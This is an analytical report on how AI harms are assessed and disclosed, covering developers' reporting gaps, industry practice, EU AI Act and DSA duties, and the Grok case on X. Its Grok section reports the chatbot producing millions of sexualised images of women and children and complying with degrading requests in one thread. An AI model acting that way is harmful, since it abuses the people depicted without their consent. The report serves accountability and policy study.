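The table has no third-party results on labour, because outsiders cannot use a model's outputs to learn about the people who labelled its training data. They would need to know, for example, how many labellers worked on each task, and in which countries. Journalists and unions can learn some of this from workers, but only the developer and its contractors have the full records.

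If a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can run the model and measure how much electricity an answer takes, but they can't measure the energy that went into training it. The study found 18 third-party environmental results for Google's models, some of which are open, and none for Anthropic's, which are closed.

Estimating emissions from energy use also requires knowing where the electricity was used. Suppose training a model took 10 million kilowatt-hours. This would cause 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 7,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 700 grams. One interviewee complained that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal even the postcode of their data centres, so a developer may lack the information it needs to report its emissions.

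The developer also holds the information about training costs and the sources of the training data. Outsiders can estimate the costs from the number of chips and how long they ran, but only if the developer discloses both figures.

### Why developers leave them out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the gaps. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them graphs of the results before asking for explanations. The answers are informed opinions about the causes.

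One company employee said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. A lack of staff and good methods also limited reporting, especially at non-profits. Sensitive content gets more attention, partly because it is easier to define and measure and because a chatbot that produces slurs embarrasses any company that uses it.

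The researchers distinguish reporting gaps caused by difficulty from those caused by developers' priorities. They attribute the gap in environmental reporting to priorities, which is reasonable because developers that published figures in 2022 evidently knew how to. They attribute the gaps in privacy and labour reporting to difficulty, arguing that reliable methods are lacking. This is more convincing for privacy, where a developer has to work out what personal data a model might reveal, than for labour. A developer needs no new method to publish its labellers' hourly pay, and the researchers list established standards for such work, including the Fairwork principles.

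Developers also have a competitive reason not to publish, since one that reports an unflattering emissions figure can look worse than a rival that emits more but publishes nothing. One company interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

### Who assesses harm inside companies

Published documents don't show how much work a company has done internally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do this work.

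In the earlier studies, assessments mostly depended on individual employees who cared about the subject. Some discovered a bias by chance or discussed it informally with colleagues, and companies often acted only after a public complaint. Studies since 2023 describe specialist engineers, ethics and policy staff, and user researchers, as well as regular fairness tests, internal audits and committees drawn from several departments. Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

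The timing of the work has improved less. Some teams now consider bias while defining the problem a system should solve. But users usually become involved only after the developers have settled the main features, and often indirectly, through staff who interview customers or handle complaints.

Assessors often have little authority. They typically work to product teams' deadlines and budgets, and managers may resist when an assessment would cost money or delay a launch. Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical and psychological studies. Such boards remain rare, and they often lack clear powers, money or a role in the main development process.

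More than 120 of the 161 studies mention a lack of organisational support, and more than 120 find that even the staff responsible lack expertise or training. In one study, practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. More than 100 studies report that guidelines and tools are too general for the product at hand. Start-ups have the hardest time, because they have few staff to spare and may be struggling to survive.

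Other obstacles limit outside participation. Companies restrict the collection of demographic data, which makes it harder to recruit people from marginalised groups. Managers are reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders. Data labellers may notice that an instruction is biased, but they often work for a contractor and have no way to tell the developer. With generative AI, one company may build the model and another the product. The model's developer may never see how people use the product, and the product's developer may not know how the model was trained.

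This evidence has limits. Most of the studies concern systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies and only two ran controlled experiments, so we know much more about what practitioners experience than about which practices reduce harm. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they have expertise but also some stake in how the field looks.

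The review describes assessments becoming more formal after 2023, while Reuel and colleagues found that developers published less detail on bias and the environment over time. The findings may differ because the two studies cover different companies, since the review includes healthcare, finance and many other industries. Or developers may now test more but publish less, perhaps because legal and public relations staff check the results first. If so, a report with little detail is poor evidence that a company did little work, though its customers still can't benefit from work it doesn't publish.

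### A system card from September 2026

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. It also covers harms to people and society: political bias, surveillance, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), and risks to children, mental health and election integrity.

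Anthropic tested the model on single messages and longer conversations. The model did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on child safety and mental health. Its answers to political prompts were slightly more even-handed, and its scores on elections were slightly lower, though within the margin of error. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations.

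The company also simulated a covert influence campaign to see how well a model could plan and run one. It used a version with reduced safety training, which shows what the model might do if someone got past its safeguards. That version was more capable than Claude Opus 5. In separate tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared.

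These results are unflattering, and Anthropic deserves credit for including them in the summary. Some concern harms outside the seven categories, which cover only base systems. A developer could report thoroughly on influence operations and barely raise its score on the scale Reuel and colleagues used.

But most of the summary's findings on social harm are comparisons with earlier models. If a new model handles suicidal users about as well as the old one, a hospital still doesn't know whether either is good enough for its patients.

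Anthropic doesn't say in its summary of the safeguards tests whether people affected by these harms helped to write the prompts, define a good answer or judge the results. This matters a good deal for mental health, because a clinician may approve of a reply that immediately lists crisis services, while someone who has been suicidal may recognise it as the kind of reply that made them stop talking. A developer could state in a few lines of its card who took part, at what stage, and what it changed as a result.

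An earlier card from Anthropic lists separate tests for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity, as well as BBQ. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site, improved the model's handling of harm. A company that builds on the model without those instructions may therefore get worse results than claude.ai users.

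OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests from real use and from human red teaming. Real requests help assessors find cases they might not have imagined, but supplying those requests didn't let users decide what counts as harm.

Anthropic has since published a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a contents list that follows the card's numbering and includes chapters on safeguards and agents, with a section on malicious influence campaigns. Anthropic therefore seems to cover influence operations regularly.

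### Templates, safe harbours and compulsory disclosure

Reuel and colleagues suggest several remedies based on the patterns in their data and on the interviews. Neither they nor Deng and colleagues tested whether the remedies would improve reporting, so the case for each depends mainly on whether it addresses a known cause.

A standard template would make reports easier to compare and save small developers from inventing their own. It would help less with companies that know how to report their emissions but prefer not to. It could also encourage box-ticking, which practitioners in many of the reviewed studies already complain about. Designing the template with the people who will use it may help. One group developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, who found it practical.

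The most useful field in a template might be "not assessed", with a space for the reason. The researchers found no report among the 186 release reports that deliberately disclosed the absence of an evaluation.

A safe harbour for researchers is a commitment not to sue them or close their accounts for testing a system in good faith. It would help most with research on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. It wouldn't reveal labellers' pay or a data centre's electricity use, because permission to test a model doesn't give anyone access to a company's records. It also wouldn't direct researchers to neglected models. Third-party evaluations concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, and extending them to others would take funding.

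Reuel and colleagues also propose a safe harbour for developers that report in good faith, to address the fear that an honest report will become evidence in a lawsuit. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape liability for mistreating workers by describing the mistreatment in its system card. It would be safer to protect the act of reporting and leave liability for the underlying conduct unchanged.

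Compulsory disclosure, which some laws now require in part, is the only one of these remedies that makes developers publish facts they would rather keep private. It also removes the competitive disadvantage of being open, because every rival has to publish too. The industry review supports the idea that law changes priorities. Practitioners consistently ranked privacy as their most important concern, which the reviewers link to data protection law. Some companies created new policies and posts just because they expected a law.

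Only 17% of release reports mentioned privacy, despite data protection laws. Companies can respond to a duty to protect data by setting up compliance departments without publishing much, so a law meant to inform the public has to require publication explicitly.

The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that companies may comply only on paper. Deng and colleagues cite research on American anti-discrimination law, under which courts accepted employers' formal procedures as evidence of diligence even where practices hadn't changed. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of demanding exhaustive forms. Reuel and colleagues add that heavy reporting duties could burden small developers and those in the Global South. Public tools for recording computing and energy use would reduce this burden.

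These objections favour a short list of duties over a long one. Large developers could be required to publish how much energy they used in training and where they used it, the pay and conditions of data workers, the categories of harm they didn't assess, and what they changed because of their assessments. Independent researchers with legal protection and funding could then do more of the testing for bias and sensitive content, where developers have the most reason to choose tests that make their models look good.

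## What the law requires, and the case of Grok on X

Two European laws require some organisations to assess harm from generative AI. From December 2027, the AI Act will require certain organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the harm their services could do to society. This duty has applied to X, formerly Twitter, since 2023, but X's chatbot, Grok, still posted millions of sexualised images around New Year 2026.

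### Fundamental rights assessments under the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They need an assessment only for the "high-risk" uses on a list in the Act, such as marking exams, choosing job applicants or deciding who gets benefits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with its recent amendments marked. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

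- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and update the assessment when the facts change.

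The list covers scope, stakeholders and anticipation fairly well. It doesn't require the deployer to rank the harms or test the system's outputs. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require it, so a deployer can identify deaf pupils as an affected group without speaking to any of them.

The duty also depends on how a model is used, not on the model itself. A public school that uses a language model to mark exams will need an assessment. It won't need one for the worksheet image generator described earlier, even if a pupil could use the tool to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, because making pictures isn't on the high-risk list.

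### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Legislators adopted it on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), keeps the required contents of the Article 27 fundamental rights assessment but replaces paragraphs 4 and 5. Many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under privacy law. Under the old paragraph 4, the fundamental rights assessment was meant to complement it. Under the new one, a deployer that has already met some of the Article 27 obligations through its data protection assessment may refer to the relevant sections or copy them in.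 Paragraph 5 already required the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, to write a template questionnaire, which must now leave room for those references.

This saves duplicated work, but it could also narrow the assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society organisations, welcomes the survival of Article 27 but warns that deployers might cite a data protection assessment instead of completing the rest of the Article 27 assessment. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments. An assessment with that focus could miss a language model that marks down essays written in a regional dialect, because the model could do so while keeping every pupil's data secure.

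The Omnibus also moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which Article 27 doesn't cover, the start date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before their deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. EDRi points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early.

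### Systemic risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) groups the "systemic risks" these services must assess into four categories: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, threats to democratic processes, and public health. The last category also includes the protection of children, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being.

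The law firm Slaughter and May explains that companies must carry out the assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The additional assessment matters for generative AI because a company can add an image editor the week after finishing its annual report. Companies must also reduce the risks they find, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. They must consider each risk's severity and probability, as in the human-rights approach to ranking.

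The size threshold leaves a large gap. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated with" is a broad term here. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, while another 22 had pages that placed their name and biography or portrait beside a link to an app for making such images. Most of this material was on small sites, often outside the EU, that the DSA's strongest duties don't cover.

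X is well above the threshold, so its failure can't be blamed on that gap.

### Sexualised images on X

X has used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can tag the chatbot's account in a reply to anyone's post, and it answers publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs.

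*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that interest in Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards". News outlets quoted this as an admission, but a chatbot's output isn't evidence that its developer had investigated anything.

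On 8 January, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com.

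### How researchers arrived at 23,000 images of children

The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to Red Hot Cyber, an AI model classified the images, and people then checked all those of children by hand. The group counted 101 sexualised images of children, about 0.5% of the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the next step, in which CCDH applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images:

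101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

A count of 101 in a sample of this size gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The manual check should have removed most adults the model had mistaken for children, but it couldn't recover children the model had missed, so the true number may be higher.

CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Some of the 101 images may therefore be degrading without meeting the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's estimate does not establish that 23,000 is a minimum or that every image meets the legal definition.

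Other counts confirm that the problem was enormous but differ on the details. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images with two AI models and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images sexualised women. CCDH's figure of three million sexualised images covers men and children as well as women. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Thirty of them, or 0.15%, showed girls or young women in minimal clothing who appeared to be 18 or under. That is less than a third of CCDH's rate, but six of the eight days came before the surge of 31 December, and Bouchaud doesn't describe the images as a random sample.

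X was also slow to remove the images it had published. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

### The Commission's investigation

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It is also examining whether X carried out the separate assessment that the DSA requires before launching a critical new function, and sent it to the Commission. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it had not yet reached a verdict.

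The case was still open in early December. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, described X as under investigation, and two days later Vergnolle treated the outcome as undecided. X has been fined €120 million under the DSA in a separate matter, for breaches that included its blue checkmarks, and is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

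| Claim | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok posted sexualised images of women and children on X | Three separate analyses of its images | Established |
| About 23,000 of the images showed children | CCDH's sample, scaled up | A reasonable estimate, under a broad definition |
| Three annual risk reports by X never assessed Grok | Vergnolle's reading of the reports | A researcher's finding that others can check |
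| X broke its duty to assess and reduce the risks | The Commission's investigation | Suspected, with no decision |
| xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and left out standard safeguards | Accusations that Vergnolle cites, including a legal complaint | Alleged |

A case against Meta gives some idea of what could follow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It appeared on 3 December, more than two and a half years after the investigation began. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta didn't properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and didn't sufficiently examine tactics scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures recommending investments. Meta can now inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms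 its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Meta findings, though provisional, suggest that to satisfy the Commission, a company must name a risk in its report and also know how people cause the harm.

### Which step failed

Vergnolle read three annual risk reports by X and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok's legal and technical links to X make it either part of X's service or a "related system", which platforms must also assess under the DSA. The full study hasn't appeared yet, and the Commission may reason differently. But a chatbot that posts pictures on X in reply to users seems clearly relevant to the spread of illegal content there.

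The assessment therefore went wrong at its first step, the scope, and seems to have gone wrong at the next one too. According to Vergnolle, X's reports treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. This approach covers children who use X but overlooks those whose photographs other people upload. These children may not have accounts, and age checks would not protect them.

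X also ranked the risks poorly. In one report, it called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it was managing the problem, and classed dissemination of the material as a "low risk item". X may have been rating the risk that remained after its safeguards. The low rating would also be easier to defend if X wrote the report before Grok could edit photographs, but Vergnolle doesn't give the year. Even so, this harm is about as severe and irreversible as any on a platform, and confidence in existing safeguards is a weak reason to rank it low when a new tool can get round them.

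The scope error did the most damage, because a team that leaves Grok out of its assessment can't consider whom Grok might depict or how bad the results might be. X may have repeated part of this error in its 2026 assessment. Scott and Jahangir report that X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a risk from material made elsewhere. By then, X's own chatbot had produced millions of such images.

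### Whether qualitative work could have helped

X could have known without interviews that people would use an image editor to undress women, because apps for that purpose had existed for years. A tester could have found the fault in minutes by uploading a photograph and asking Grok to undress the person in it. Qualitative work would have been more useful for finding out how the harm would happen on X and what would prevent it.

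Bouchaud's report shows what reading can add to automated analysis. The automated analysis showed that 53% of the images depicted people in minimal clothing. By reading the requests behind the pictures of young people, Bouchaud found a pattern in which teenagers posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then replied asking Grok for degrading versions. In one thread, the requests included sexualised pictures, a Nazi uniform, and a monster with a disability, and Grok complied every time. A nudity filter would not have blocked the images of the uniform or the monster.

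The examples come from a single thread, so they can't show how common the pattern was. Two of Bouchaud's findings suggest the thread wasn't an isolated case. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor celebrities. When users addressed Grok in a reply, for whatever purpose, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time.

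Women and teenagers who post pictures on X know what strangers write in reply. If X had shown the new editing function to a few groups of them before launch and asked how people would use it, they would very likely have predicted this misuse. They might also have suggested a better remedy than X's, which was to restrict revealing clothes. Users then moved on to leotards. One woman quoted by Conger and colleagues objected to the lack of consent, telling Grok "I didn't give you my permission". A rule against editing a stranger's photograph without consent would have covered the bikini, the leotard and the uniform.

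None of this would have helped if the company preferred to launch anyway. Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, X's problem was less a lack of information than an unwillingness to act on it, and X would have ignored a workshop report as it did the other warnings. The DSA requires companies to send an assessment to the Commission before launch partly to deal with this kind of unwillingness.

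### The ban that followed

The Omnibus added two prohibitions to the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies may not market a system designed to produce either kind of material. They also may not market one where such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, unless it has reasonable safeguards and they correct misuse they observe or people report.

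A developer can hardly meet that standard without anticipating misuse and monitoring for it after release, so the ban indirectly requires some harm assessment. The preamble also helps red teamers by treating testing for compliance as a possible legitimate reason to generate child abuse material, where national law allows it. Testers in other countries still need legal advice before doing so.

But the ban would miss much of what happened on X. The preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or depict sexually explicit activity, so most pictures of women in bikinis would seem to fall outside the ban. The rule on children uses the definition in an earlier EU directive, so a picture of a child in swimwear isn't automatically covered either. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new provisions when it hadn't enforced its existing ones. The DSA fits the bikini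 pictures better, since the risks it lists include gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being, whether or not a given picture is illegal.

### ChatGPT and the other 2026 reports

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the DSA's strictest rules to a generative AI assistant in its own right. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. It says the obligations start to apply in January 2027, while Slaughter and May says OpenAI must comply by then. The DSA gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply, so the exact date depends on when it received the decision.

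A harder question is what OpenAI will have to assess. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and much of what people do with it involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", a phrase that part of Vergnolle's argument about Grok also depends on. If it doesn't count, OpenAI might try to leave out the months-long conversations in which users became delusional or dependent, since those harms come mostly from chatting. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA would still let regulators look at how the underlying model affects well-being. A clear ruling on Grok would make it harder for OpenAI to justify leaving those conversations out.

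OpenAI will also face a timing problem, because it must make the first decision about which of a year's many updates is "critical". Slaughter and May notes that generative systems change rapidly and that there is little guidance on assessing them under the DSA. The designation should still help outsiders, because approved researchers will be able to request data that they cannot get by prompting the chatbot.

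Platforms already under the DSA are paying more attention to generative AI. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 assessments, but considered it across all kinds of harm in 2026. Google added the risks of people using AI when they are thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, a shopping site, described fake reviews that are increasingly hard to tell from real ones. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that included all the synthetic content on the platform.

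These reports show what companies chose to consider, and Scott and Jahangir warn that they don't establish whether users are safe. Some companies had not yet published theirs, and Scott and Jahangir's tool for searching the reports can miss passages that use different words from the search. Independent audits provide some check. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site. Its auditor rejected the company's reasons and, for the second year in a row, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. This suggests that auditors can contradict the companies they audit, though it takes a regulator to make a company change what it does.

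### Voluntary guidance

Organisations outside these laws can use voluntary guides, which are more practical in some respects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It describes 12 risks, including invented facts, harmful bias and environmental damage, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, covers when and how to conduct an impact assessment, how to document it, and how to consider effects on individuals, groups and society. Unlike Article 27, it isn't limited to certain deployers and high-risk uses, so the school with the worksheet generator could follow it.

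Neither guide gives an authority the power to inspect an assessment or fine a company for a bad one, so, like voluntary reporting, the guides work best where a customer or an insurer insists on them. NIST's profile specifically lists synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults, and it had been public for 17 months when people began asking Grok to make such material.
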